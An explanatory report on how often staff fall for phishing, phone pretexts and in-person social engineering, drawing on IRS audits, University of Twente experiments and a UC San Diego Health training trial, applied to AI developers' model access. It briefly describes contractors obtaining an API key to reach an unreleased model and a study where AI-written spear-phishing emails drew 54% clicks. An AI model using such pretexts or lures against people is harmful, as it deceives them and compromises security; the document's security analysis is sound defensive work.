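# Staff susceptibility to social engineering at AI developers: base rates, training and AI-generated attacks

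## What a susceptibility rate measures

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving an attacker access or information, or into taking another action the attacker wants. It doesn't require a software flaw. How often would it work on the people who have access to an AI developer's most valuable models?

No AI developer appears to have published a susceptibility rate for its own staff. Existing measurements come from hospitals, universities, government offices and companies in other industries, and range from about 1% to over 70%. The range is wide partly because testers counted different acts, calculated rates over different groups of people and used different pretexts.

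### The kinds of deception

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually an email with a link or an attachment. *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the standard example of an email that seems to come from a credit card company, suggests there is a problem and asks for account details. The story in such a message is called the lure.

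Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient, such as an email to an engineer that mentions the talk she gave last week and links to a supposed recording. Some people use the term more loosely. IEEE notes that the US standards institute NIST applies it to any highly targeted phishing attack, so a message aimed at a whole finance department might qualify.

Vishing is social engineering by phone call, such as when a caller claims to be from the IT desk and asks for a login code. Smishing is social engineering by text message, typically one about an expiring password with a link to a copy of the company's login page.

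Pretexting can happen over any of these channels. The attacker invents an identity or a situation to make a request seem legitimate, for instance by posing as a new colleague who still lacks access to a shared folder. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company's yearly study of security incidents, describes pretexting as building a trusted relationship through made-up scenarios, often by voice.

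### What the staff of an AI developer hold

The obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Weights are also the easiest asset to protect, because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. The know-how behind them is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that this know-how is in training code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence work and other non-technical routes as highly feasible at all five of its levels of attacker capability, but the study did not measure how often such attempts succeed.

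An earlier RAND report on the theft of model weights listed social engineering among the ways to compromise existing credentials (passwords, login codes and keys), according to *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

A working login can be valuable to an attacker who never steals a model's weights, because staff can use models that the public cannot. SiliconANGLE described a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an unreleased model more capable than its Mythos 5 and "heavily used" by its own employees. In an incident at the same company, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and used it to reach Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon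 filters off* recounts that the access path stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Nobody took any weights. The report of the incident mentions a technical flaw and no deceived employee, but an attacker who tricked someone into handing over a similar key would have had the same access.

### Which act counts

A susceptibility rate is the share of people approached who do what the attacker wants, and it means little unless both the act and the group are stated. One employer's records can yield very different rates, so a report can make the same staff look more or less susceptible by choosing which accurate figure to use. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses 17 rounds of simulated phishing (harmless test emails an organisation sends its own staff) at a large US research university between 2016 and 2020,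 covering 19,341 employees and 192,840 emails. Recipients opened 35% of the emails in the rounds that tracked opening, clicked the link in 12.5% of all emails, and entered a password 3% of the time in the rounds where that was possible.

Official definitions don't settle which act counts as falling for a phish. NIST lists several. One covers any attempt to acquire sensitive data through a fraudulent email or website. Under another, the victim reveals information that lets the attacker log in as them, so a click alone is not yet a successful phish. There is still good reason to count clicks, because opening a page can be enough to install malware. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a study at UC San Diego Health, counted every click as a failure, and some of its simulated attacks were of this "drive-by" kind. Testers who work by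 phone count other acts, such as changing a password on request or running a program.

Some recorded clicks come from software. During two months of the San Diego trial, a wrong setting let Microsoft's automatic link checker open links in some of the test emails, and the researchers had to delete every click that came from a Microsoft address.

### Divided by whom

For *Phishing in an Academic Community*, Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2018) sent phishing emails to 1,350 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, who did not know about the study. They then invited everyone who had opened an email to fill in a survey. This one experiment produced three click rates.

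| Group | Students | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an email | 1,350 | 741 | 55% |
| Opened it | 1,246 | 741 | 59% |
| Answered the survey | 482 | 339 | 70% |

The increase from 55% to 59% comes from a harmless difference in how the rate was counted. The increase to 70% arose because students who had clicked were more likely to answer the survey. By the study's counts, 46% of them filled it in, compared with 28% of those who opened the email but did not click the link. A reader who saw only the 70% figure would greatly overestimate how effective the emails were.

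The right base for a susceptibility rate depends on its purpose. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) argues for counting only people who opened the email, since the rest never saw the warning the experiment was testing. Everyone targeted is the better base for estimating an attacker's chances, because the attacker can't write only to people who will open the message.

A simulation's rate per email sent leaves out the mail filter, which a real attacker has to get past first. Before a simulation, the security team normally instructs the filter to let the test messages through. When that instruction failed for one group in each of two months at San Diego, the filter caught nearly all of the emails, and Ho and colleagues dropped those groups from the data. They also removed accounts that nobody had logged into. Their rates therefore describe active employees who received the message.

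### Which lure, and which people

The lure matters at least as much as any of this. Click rates in the San Diego trial ran from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the story in the email. Christian Dameff, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" Click rates among the Maryland students were higher and also varied with the lure. Of the students who received each email, 45% clicked on a fake PayPal bill, 42% on a fake notice from the IT department, and 78% on a gift card tied to the campus spring festival. All three emails contained deliberate mistakes.

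The routine tests that companies run on their own staff produce the lowest published rates. The median click rate in Verizon's data is 1.4% for email and 2% for simulations by phone and text, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), an announcement from a firm that sells such tests. Verizon presents the gap as a 40% higher rate, which amounts to six extra clicks per thousand people. Experiments with personalised messages produce much higher rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) recorded clicks from 12% of a control group and from 54% of the people who received emails that an AI system had researched and written. That study had 101 participants in four groups, so each percentage is based on a few dozen people at most.

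It also matters whether people know they are being tested, because volunteers who are looking out for tricks are a poor guide to how distracted employees will behave. Some researchers ask volunteers to role-play an office worker sorting an inbox, and others send unannounced emails. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* did both. In the unannounced test, the click rate was 37% with a security warning and 49% without one. The warning made more difference in the role-play.

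The share of breaches that involve social engineering is also often mistaken for a susceptibility rate. In Verizon's latest data, phishing played a part in 16% of breaches and pretexting in 6%. These percentages describe only successful attacks, so without a count of failed attempts, they can't be used to estimate how likely the next attempt is to work.

### One attempt and many

An attacker seldom needs to fool a particular person. Any one of fifty people with the right access may do, and then the rate per attempt badly understates the danger. Call the chance of deceiving one person p. The chance that this person holds firm is 1 − p, and the chance that n people all hold firm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that at least one of them is deceived is

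1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of falling for an attack, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 64%.

| Rate per attempt (p) | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that one person's response is unrelated to another's. Real attempts usually aren't. If all fifty people get the same lure, their responses all depend on how convincing it is. Suppose half of an attacker's lures fool nobody and the other half fool 4% of recipients. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success among fifty drops to about 43%, because half of the campaigns use a lure that fools nobody.

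Repeated attempts on the same people aren't independent either. In the university logs, employees who had clicked in one round clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to lasting differences between people. At San Diego, 9.7% of employees had clicked after one month and 56% had clicked at least once after eight. If clicks were independent, the trial's average rate would have produced a total of roughly 65%. The formula overestimates the total there, but a modest monthly rate still added up to more than half the workforce.

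### From a deception to usable access

The conversion rate is the share of successful deceptions that give the attacker usable access. A stolen password may be out of date or belong to someone who can't reach anything important. It may also be useless on its own if the company uses phishing-resistant login, which requires a hardware key or passkey that works only on the genuine site. Such a login can push the conversion rate for stolen passwords close to zero without changing how often employees click.

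Multiplying p by the conversion rate before applying the formula accounts for conversion. If one deception in four leads to access, the 2% becomes 0.5%, and the chance of at least one success among fifty people falls from 64% to 22%. The one-in-four rate is illustrative. It resembles the ratio of passwords entered to links clicked at the university, but those two figures cover different sets of emails, and obtaining a password is not the same as gaining access. The line between deception and conversion is partly a matter of choice. A tester who counts clicks will report a higher susceptibility and a lower conversion rate than one who counts passwords, so combining one tester's susceptibility with the other's conversion rate gives a meaningless result.

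The same arithmetic helps the defender when applied to the reporting rate, the share of recipients who alert the security team. Employees reported 5.6% of the emails in the university logs. At that rate, again assuming independence, the chance that at least one of fifty recipients reports the email is about 94%. But the report can come too late. When Diaz and colleagues sent out the gift card email, the students' events board posted a warning within a few hours, and by then the vast majority of the students who would fall for the email already had.

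### Carrying the rates over to AI developers

None of the rates above was measured at an AI developer, so applying one there requires accounting for differences in the staff and the attackers. AI developers' staff are more technical than hospital or university employees, which probably helps somewhat. Among the Maryland students who opened the fake IT notice, 22% of engineering and computing majors clicked, compared with 68% of arts and humanities majors. For the gift card lure, the figures were 74% and 95%, so a technical education offered much less protection against the better lure.

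Someone trying to steal a frontier model can also spend weeks on one person, which no monthly test email imitates. The closest published tests are live attempts by phone or in person, and these are scarce. Verizon's comparison is based on 35 phone and text campaigns, and its researchers "struggled to find companies" that run them.

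## Test calls and visits at the US tax agency and the University of Twente

US government inspectors and researchers at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, ran some of the few live tests with published counts. Between 2001 and 2007, the inspectors made three rounds of test calls to staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The Twente researchers tried to trick their own colleagues in person, by phone and by email. In most of the groups called or visited, between a third and 70% of people did what the stranger asked. Those rates are far higher than the rates from routine test emails, but the tests are small and the IRS ones are about two decades old.

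### Three rounds of calls to the IRS

In August 2001, inspectors from the office that audits the IRS phoned 100 IRS employees with a contractor's help. They asked each employee to change their password to one the caller suggested, and 71 agreed.

*While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, 2005) gives the best account of the method. It covers a repeat of the test in December 2004, when auditors called 100 people, including managers, and posed as IT help desk staff fixing a network problem. They asked each person to give their login name and temporarily change their password to one the caller supplied. Thirty-five people did both, which gave the caller a complete set of credentials. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2007) summarised a third round for Congress, in which callers used the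 same pretext on 102 people and 61 complied.

| Round | Complied | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 71 of 100 | 71% | 61–79% |
| December 2004 | 35 of 100 | 35% | 26–45% |
| 2007 | 61 of 102 | 60% | 50–69% |

The intervals, calculated here with Wilson's formula for percentages from small samples, show how far chance could have moved each result if the inspectors had drawn names at random. In 2004 they instead picked the 100 by judgement from 68,083 employees who had network access and worked outside the IT and security departments, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. They chose the sample size to match the 2001 test and to let the available staff finish the calls in a day or two. Leaving out IT and security staff excluded the people most likely to know how a genuine help desk behaves, which matters for an AI developer, where a large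 part of the workforce is technical.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, a memo to reporters, applied the 60% to all of the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors and concluded that almost 60,000 were susceptible to hackers. Even with a random sample of 102, the plausible range would have been about 50,000 to 69,000. The estimate also assumes that giving in to a call is a fixed trait, although whether someone complies might depend on the caller and how busy they are at the time.

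### Why employees complied

After the 2004 calls, the 35 people who had changed their passwords told the auditors why. Some hadn't heard of social engineering or didn't know the password rules. Others were happy to help in any way once the caller mentioned the help desk. Some were having network problems, so the call made sense to them. A hundred office workers will nearly always include a few with a slow connection, so a caller who claims to be fixing the network will eventually reach one.

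A few employees questioned who the caller was and looked for the name in the agency's address book. They couldn't find it, because the auditors had made it up, but they changed the password anyway. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. Such checks only help if employees end the call when they can't find the name, and if managers are harder to fool than their staff.

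Ignorance of the rules explains only part of this. IRS policy told staff not to share their passwords with anyone, whatever the person's position, and to refuse any new password that didn't arrive in a sealed envelope. Employees had to acknowledge the rules before they got access to a system and again every year. When the auditors revealed the test, some of those who had complied with the caller admitted they had known they shouldn't. A spokesman for the inspectors went further in Datamation, saying that "most everyone knew they weren't supposed to do it." The written audit is probably the better guide, since it lists ignorance of the rules among the reasons. But both accounts include people who knew the rule and broke it within minutes of picking up the phone, and it isn't obvious that teaching them the rule again would have helped.

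The Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007) notes that only eight of the 102 employees in the 2007 round reported the call, although the agency's security rules required it. CBS News' *Official* says the eight contacted the inspectors or the IRS security offices to check whether the caller was genuine.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how likely an attacker is to get a password before anybody raises the alarm. Suppose the attacker works down a list of employees, and none of the eight who raised the alarm was among the 61 who complied. Then 61 of the 102 calls end with a password, eight end with an alarm and the other 33 end with neither. The probability that a password comes first is 61/(61 + 8), or about 88%. The attacker is even more likely to get a password before the security team responds, because a report doesn't protect the next person on the list until somebody acts on it.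 In 2004 the head of IRS security emailed a warning to all staff within two days of the last test call, after the auditors had told him the results. That was quick for a large agency, but a real attacker would already have had 35 passwords.

### Did the awareness campaigns work?

The drop from 71% in 2001 to 35% in 2004 and the rise to 60% in 2007 are both too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. The 11-point difference between 2001 and 2007 could easily be chance, so the low 2004 result is the one that needs explaining.

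The timing of the calls may explain this. The IRS held a Computer Security Awareness Week from 29 November to 3 December 2004, and the auditors made their calls that December. Many of the people they reached had probably seen a reminder about passwords in the previous few weeks.

A week after the 2004 calls, the agency sent staff a longer piece on social engineering. It also added the subject, with example scenarios, to its mandatory annual online security course and promised further reminders with employees' pay statements. In 2007, 60% of those called still complied. The inspectors, quoted by CBS News, wrote that "the corrective actions have not been effective." If the timing explanation is right, a reminder in the same month as the calls had more effect than three years of annual courses.

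The audits can't establish that, because nobody designed them as an experiment. The contractor who helped in 2001 may have been more persuasive than the auditors who made the calls in 2004. The inspectors describe the scenarios only as similar, so the wording may have differed in ways that could matter a lot on the phone. They chose their samples by judgement, so one round may have included more people from a cautious office. The audits also had no comparison group of employees who had missed the awareness week and got the same call in the same month.

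In 2005 the inspectors asked the IRS to give employees periodic reminders with examples. In 2007 they asked for reminders again, along with regular internal test calls and more emphasis on disciplining employees whose carelessness caused security violations. The IRS agreed, and the Journal of Accountancy reported that the agency planned a more extensive test of its own for fiscal 2008.

### Asking for keys at Twente

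The experiments at the University of Twente had comparison groups. In one of them, strangers walked up to 118 university employees and asked for their office keys. Some had earlier received a leaflet warning about such tricks and a small object to remind them of it. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned.

The percentages nearly give away the counts behind them. Since 62.5% is exactly five-eighths, the number of unwarned employees must be a multiple of eight. Only two such numbers leave a warned group in which 37.0% is possible:

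| Possible split of the 118 | Unwarned, gave keys | Warned, gave keys |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 54 | 40 of 64 | 20 of 54 |
| 72 and 46 | 45 of 72 | 17 of 46 |

Either way, the approximate 95% intervals are 50–73% without a warning and 25–51% with one. More than a third of the warned employees still gave a stranger their office keys. The warning lowered the rate by about 25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 43 points, so it very probably helped, but the effect could be modest or very large.

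Two later summaries give slightly different numbers. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) and CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article by the lead researcher for a British centre that studies security threats, both put the rate at 59% for people who had not been warned and 37% for those who had. In groups of this size, the difference between 62.5% and 59% is two or three people.

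### A warning that wore off in two weeks

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) investigated how long a warning helps people resist a phone scam. It imitated a common scam in which the caller claims to be from Microsoft's technical department. The scam was well known in the Netherlands. In 2014, 856 people complained about it to the Dutch fraud help desk, and 88 of them, about 10%, admitted that they had paid. That figure isn't a susceptibility rate, because it leaves out everyone who got a call and didn't complain.

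The researchers' version had the same stages. A caller told an employee that their computer was sending out spam, offered to help, and asked them to download a program from an unfamiliar website and run it. Four bachelor's students, 22 years old on average, made all the calls on one ordinary Monday, using the same script. They reached 48 doctoral students, postdocs, and assistant and associate professors from nine research groups in a single building. These employees are probably more like an AI developer's research staff than the people the IRS inspectors called.

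The researchers had randomly chosen some departments to receive a warning. Secretaries, who didn't know about the experiment, emailed their colleagues a leaflet on how scammers operate and how to respond. They also handed out card holders with a short printed reminder to verify requests and report incidents. Some departments got these one week before the calls and others two weeks before. Earlier studies had not settled whether the effect of a warning would last that long. In one, people kept their ability to recognise phishing emails for seven days after training, and in another, health workers lost much of what they knew about resuscitation within ten weeks.

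| Group | Ran the program | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 of 26 | 46.15% | 29–65% |
| Warned one week before | 1 of 11 | 9.1% | 2–38% |
| Warned two weeks before | 6 of 11 | 54.6% | 28–79% |

Bullée and colleagues concluded that awareness campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term. This would be an important result if it held up, but it depends on very few people. Each person in a warned group accounts for nine percentage points of that group's rate. If three more people had fallen for the call in the one-week group and two fewer in the two-week group, the two groups would have had the same rate.

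The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers reported p-values of 0.03 for the gap between the unwarned and one-week groups and 0.02 for the gap between the one-week and two-week groups. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the warning had made no difference, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect. These p-values come from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable when the counts are this low. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for small tables, gives about 0.06 for both comparisons.

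Both tests assume that the 48 people responded independently, which is doubtful because people in one research group share habits and talk to each other. The researchers assigned whole departments to a condition, so with nine research groups, each condition would have contained about three. A single security-minded group in the one-week condition could have produced most of the effect.

The way the researchers sorted people makes the warning look even more effective. After the calls, they asked everyone whether they remembered the leaflet or the card holder, and counted those who didn't as unwarned. They had aimed the warning at two-thirds of the potential targets, or about 32 of the 48, but only 22 people ended up in the warned groups. So around ten people had probably received a warning and ignored or forgotten it. The 9.1% is the rate among people who remembered being warned, but an employer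 wants to know the rate among everyone it sends the warning to. If the one-week group originally had 16 members, and the five who had forgotten complied as often as unwarned people did, the rate for the whole group would be about 21%.

The University of Twente and CREST later reported that 17% of people complied with the same kind of request after a recent warning, and 40% without one. These rates may differ from the earlier ones because of a small change in who counted as warned. Adding one more person who complied to the one-week group would raise its rate from 1 of 11 (9%) to 2 of 12 (17%).

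Everyone in the two-week group remembered the warning, but more than half ran the program anyway, so forgetting can't be the explanation. Bullée and colleagues suggest that people may have read the leaflet without much attention because they assumed that scams happen to others, and that it may have been too abstract for them to recall during a real call. Something similar may have happened to the IRS employees who knew the password rule and didn't apply it. A warning that names the exact request, such as "the help desk will never ask you to change your password to one it supplies", might stay effective longer than general advice about scams, but neither the audits nor the experiments tested that.

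The University of Twente study concluded that employers should keep repeating the warning. That is sensible if the effect really fades within two weeks, but it assumes that people would keep paying attention to a warning they received every week or two.

In the two experiments in which the researchers spoke to people, age and sex had no measurable influence on who complied, though the groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up. In a separate experiment at Twente, which used email, length of service did matter. The CREST article identifies young employees with only a few years at the organisation as the most vulnerable, which would be a problem for any company that is hiring quickly.

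### How 2% and 60% can both be right

The median click rates in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) are far lower than these results, at 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and about 2% across 35 phone and text campaigns. The rate in the last IRS audit was 30 times the phone and text rate.

The IRS rate was higher even though changing a password on a stranger's instructions is a bigger step than opening a link, so the difficulty of the request doesn't explain the difference.

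The live conversation probably explains part of the difference. Verizon classes an attack as phishing if the attacker only sends a message, and as pretexting if someone interacts with the victim. An employee can ignore an email without offending anybody, but on the phone they have to refuse a person who sounds helpful and has an answer to each objection. Some of the IRS employees couldn't bring themselves to refuse even when they doubted the caller.

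Verizon's 2% is weak evidence about such conversations because it pools voice calls with text messages, which are much closer to emails than to a call from the help desk. One contributor, the testing firm Keepnet, supplied data from its customers' simulations between October 2024 and October 2025. Keepnet's announcement, published by Help Net Security, describes live calls by a human team as a service the firm offers in addition to its automated simulations. So probably few, if any, of the 35 campaigns resembled the IRS audits.

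The rates also have different denominators. The Twente researchers counted only people who were at their desks and answered the phone, while the rate for a simulated campaign normally covers everyone on the list, including those who never pick up or never read the message. If one in five people on a list answered and stayed on the line, and 60% of those complied, the rate for the whole list would be 12%, which is still above 2% but closes much of the gap.

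A median also doesn't show how successful the best campaigns were. Half of the phone and text campaigns had rates above 2%, and one of them could have had a rate of 60% without changing the median. The IRS figures each come from a single campaign with a strong pretext. The lure alone made a large difference to click rates in the San Diego hospital trial, so a typical campaign and a very good one are unlikely to have similar rates.

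The IRS rates may well be too high for a present-day workforce, because companies that pay for simulated attacks presumably also train their staff, and employees today have heard far more about scams than tax officials had in 2001. But attackers have also improved. Verizon describes a common sequence in which they first cause a nuisance, such as a flood of unwanted email, and then contact the victim as a friendly member of the help desk who can make it stop. These attackers create the problem they offer to fix, while the IRS auditors had to hope that some of the people they called were already having computer trouble.

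A larger modern test with human callers would settle much of this, but none published between 2020 and 2026 appears to have covered more employees than the IRS audits did. Firms such as Keepnet must have unpublished results from their live calls. More recently, researchers have turned to calls made by AI.

Breach statistics, such as pretexting's 6% share in Verizon's latest data, don't fill the gap, because they leave out failed attempts. They also depend on how analysts classify a case. Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways breaches begin only this year, partly because several prominent ransomware attacks began with it. Without that addition, the share of breaches that started with stolen or misused credentials would have been 16% instead of 13%. So when an attacker talked someone into giving up a login, earlier editions probably counted some of those cases only as credential abuse.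 The figures don't establish a trend either, because Verizon describes pretexting's share as roughly unchanged from the previous year in one chapter and as substantially higher in another.

Neither kind of test covers attackers who spend a long time building a relationship with their target. The IRS and Twente callers had a few minutes with someone they had never spoken to before. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involve social engineering, and in those the attackers do build such a relationship, for instance by pretending to recruit the target for a job.

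For a mass text message to a trained workforce, 2% is a reasonable starting estimate of the success rate. For a live caller with a plausible story who has already reached an employee, the available evidence suggests a rate in the tens of per cent, based mainly on the IRS range of 35% to 71% and Twente's 46%. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 2% chance per person has to approach 35 people for an even chance of at least one success, while at 35% two calls give better than even odds. Even at 9.1%, the lowest success rate that any warning achieved in these experiments, ten calls would give the attacker a 61% chance.

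At these rates of compliance, much depends on how often compliance gives an attacker access. The IRS inspectors accepted that the agency's network defences made it harder for an outsider to use the passwords, and they worried more about a disgruntled employee using a colleague's login from inside. Phishing-resistant login would now make a password alone nearly useless to either attacker. It would do much less against the Twente students' request that employees run a program, because the program would start on a computer where the employee had already logged in.

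## The phishing training trial at UC San Diego Health

The trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, had a comparison group, which the IRS audits lacked. Its groups were also much larger than those at Twente, which had fewer than a hundred people each. Between January and October 2023, the hospital system sent monthly test phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly assigned to four groups that received lessons and one that didn't. The lessons lowered the click rate by less than two percentage points on average, while the choice of lure changed it by almost thirty.

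### How the trial worked

Employees stayed in the same group throughout and received one email a month for eight months. The emails used templates from the hospital's phishing simulation vendor and imitated password notices, shared documents, HR announcements and a speeding ticket.

Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. Those in the other four groups got embedded training, a lesson that appears immediately after the click. Two of these groups got a static page of advice, and two got an interactive exercise with questions. In each pair, one group's lesson used a generic example and the other's used the email the person had just fallen for.

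Ho and colleagues, who analysed the results, also had to account for differences between lures. If an organisation sends a convincing lure in January and a clumsy one in June, its click rate will fall even if nobody has learned anything. The hospital therefore split each group at random into four tracks that received the lures in different orders. Every lure went to some people in all five groups, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained employees on the same email.

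Each group had about 3,950 people. The researchers had calculated that about 2,700 per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so they were unlikely to miss a large benefit.

### Ten lures, ten base rates

| Lure | Clicked | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 30.80% | 17,923 |
| Dress code | 27.65% | 4,954 |
| Speeding ticket | 18.60% | 17,676 |
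| Building evacuation plan | 10.33% | 17,359 |
| Document to sign | 9.63% | 23,526 |
| Shared medical document | 9.20% | 18,438 |
| Shared document | 8.99% | 15,683 |
| Benefits enrolment | 7.62% | 14,691 |
| Stolen password | 1.85% | 12,720 |
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.82% | 4,931 |

This workforce's click rate ranged from 2% to 31%, depending on the lure. The average over all the emails was 12.7%, but it would have been 10.2% without the vacation policy email, which made up 12% of the messages and produced 29% of the clicks.

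The subject of an email is a poor predictor of how many people will click. The enrolment and vacation emails both claimed to come from human resources and concerned staff benefits, but the vacation email got four times as many clicks. The two account warnings got the fewest, perhaps because employees have seen many real phishing emails of that kind.

The spread also appears outside hospitals. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 templates on just over 1,300 employees of a European holding company's 20 subsidiaries. The rate of clicks and other unsafe responses ranged from 0% to 36%. The most successful template imitated a notification from Jira, a program that software teams use to track their work, and addressed the recipient by name. Only about 90 people received it, so the 36% is imprecise, but engineers at an AI developer probably get similar notifications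 every day.

Published base rates are hard to interpret without knowing which lures were used. KnowBe4 (2025), a training vendor, reports that an average of 33.1% of employees fall for simulated phishing before training, and 41.9% in healthcare and pharmaceuticals. The San Diego control group clicked on 13.8% of emails, averaged over the ten lures, and the median email campaign in Verizon's data had a click rate of 1.4%. All of these figures could be accurate. For an AI developer, the top of the range is more informative than the average, because an attacker can choose the lure and try another if the first fails.

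### Annual training

Every employee at the hospital also had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes mostly about social engineering. People took it at different times of year, so each month's test reached some who had just finished the course and others who had taken it many months before. If the course helped and its effect faded, those who had just finished it should have clicked less.

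Staff who had taken the course more recently were not less likely to click. The odds of clicking are the chance that someone clicks divided by the chance that they don't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds ratio was 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000, p = 0.06). People whose training was older therefore clicked slightly less, which is the opposite of what a useful course would produce. The difference adds up to only about 2% lower odds over a full year, and it could easily be chance.

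This part of the study wasn't randomised, and it had no untrained group. On average, 84% of employees were up to date with the course, and the rest had last completed it over a year earlier. The comparison could therefore detect only a benefit that faded, because if the course had made everyone permanently more careful, recent and less recent trainees would have clicked equally often. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that security quiz scores returned to their old level within four or five months.

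The trial could also have missed a very short benefit. The warning at Twente seemed to stop working within two weeks, and an effect that brief at the start of the year would barely change a trend fitted over the whole year. But a course that protects people for only two weeks a year would be of little use against an attacker who can strike at any time.

### What the embedded lessons changed

The embedded lessons measurably reduced clicks. Averaged over the ten lures, the click rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the four training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates. A statistical model that adjusted for the lure, the month and each person's earlier clicks gave an odds ratio of 0.905, with a 95% interval from 0.863 to 0.950, which makes chance a poor explanation for the difference. Applied to a click rate of 13.8%, that ratio implies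 a drop of only about 1.1 points, so the better-known 1.7-point figure may slightly overstate the effect.

The benefit of training varied a lot between lures. The stolen-password email fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of trained employees, and the evacuation plan fooled 11.7% and 8.6%. For the vacation policy, the most effective lure, the rates were 31.0% and 30.7%. The lesson format made almost no difference, with average click rates of 11.9% to 12.2% across the four training groups.

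A drop from 13.8% to 12.0% does little to stop an attacker who needs only one person to click. If ten people receive the email and respond independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks falls from 77% to 72%. With fifty recipients, the chance is above 99% at either rate.

### Why the effect was so small

Employees receive embedded training only if they click on a simulated phishing email. In the median simulation about 10% clicked, so roughly 90% received none that month. Many of those who received none clicked on a later email.

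Because the lessons had low reach, the average also understates their effect on the people who saw them. The share of employees who had ever clicked grew from about a tenth to over half during the trial, so in a typical month after the first, perhaps 30% of the people in the training groups had ever seen a lesson. If the lessons affected only those people, and not colleagues they talked to, an average drop of 1.1 to 1.7 points would mean a drop of roughly four to six points among them.

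Most of the people who did get a lesson hardly looked at it.

| Lesson | Closed at once | Median time | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic static | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Generic interactive | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Contextual static | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Contextual interactive | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Over half of all training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Some sessions recorded as lasting zero seconds may be errors, because the page measured time with a script and some browsers block scripts. Even so, in an average month, about 12 of every 100 employees in the training groups clicked a phishing link and only about 3 finished the lesson.

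Employees completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so fatigue with the lessons does not explain the low completion rate. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to whatever they were doing when they opened the email. This would also explain why earlier laboratory studies found much larger benefits from training. In one of them, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training.

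### The 19% figure

The study's most encouraging result is that people who finished an interactive lesson did better on later tests than people in the interactive groups who had clicked but never finished a lesson. The odds ratio for failing a test was 0.809, with a 95% interval from 0.730 to 0.896.

The study describes this as a 19% lower likelihood of clicking, but the 19% is a reduction in the odds. Reductions in odds and likelihood are close when clicks are rare and diverge as clicks become more common. At a click rate of 12%, 19% lower odds would reduce the rate to 9.9%, a 17% lower likelihood. At a click rate of 31%, the likelihood would fall by only 14%.

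A bigger problem is that people chose whether to finish the lesson, rather than being assigned at random. Someone who answers every question on a page they could close may also read their email more carefully, and might have done better on later tests without any lesson. The researchers acknowledge this but give a reason to think the lesson itself helped. If carefulness alone explained the result, people who completed a static lesson should also have done better, but they didn't (odds ratio 1.059, interval 0.978 to 1.146).

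That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the two kinds of lesson required different amounts of effort. Employees could complete a static page by clicking a button at the bottom, but they had to answer all the questions to complete an interactive one, which would select more strongly for careful people. The completion rates support this objection for the generic lessons, where twice as many people finished the static version, but not for the contextual ones, where the rates were almost equal.

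The results for repeated lessons show how such comparisons can mislead. Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. The lessons may have done harm, perhaps by making people overconfident. But only people who kept clicking could keep completing lessons, so those who completed more may already have been more prone to click, and the model's adjustment for earlier clicks may not have fully removed that difference.

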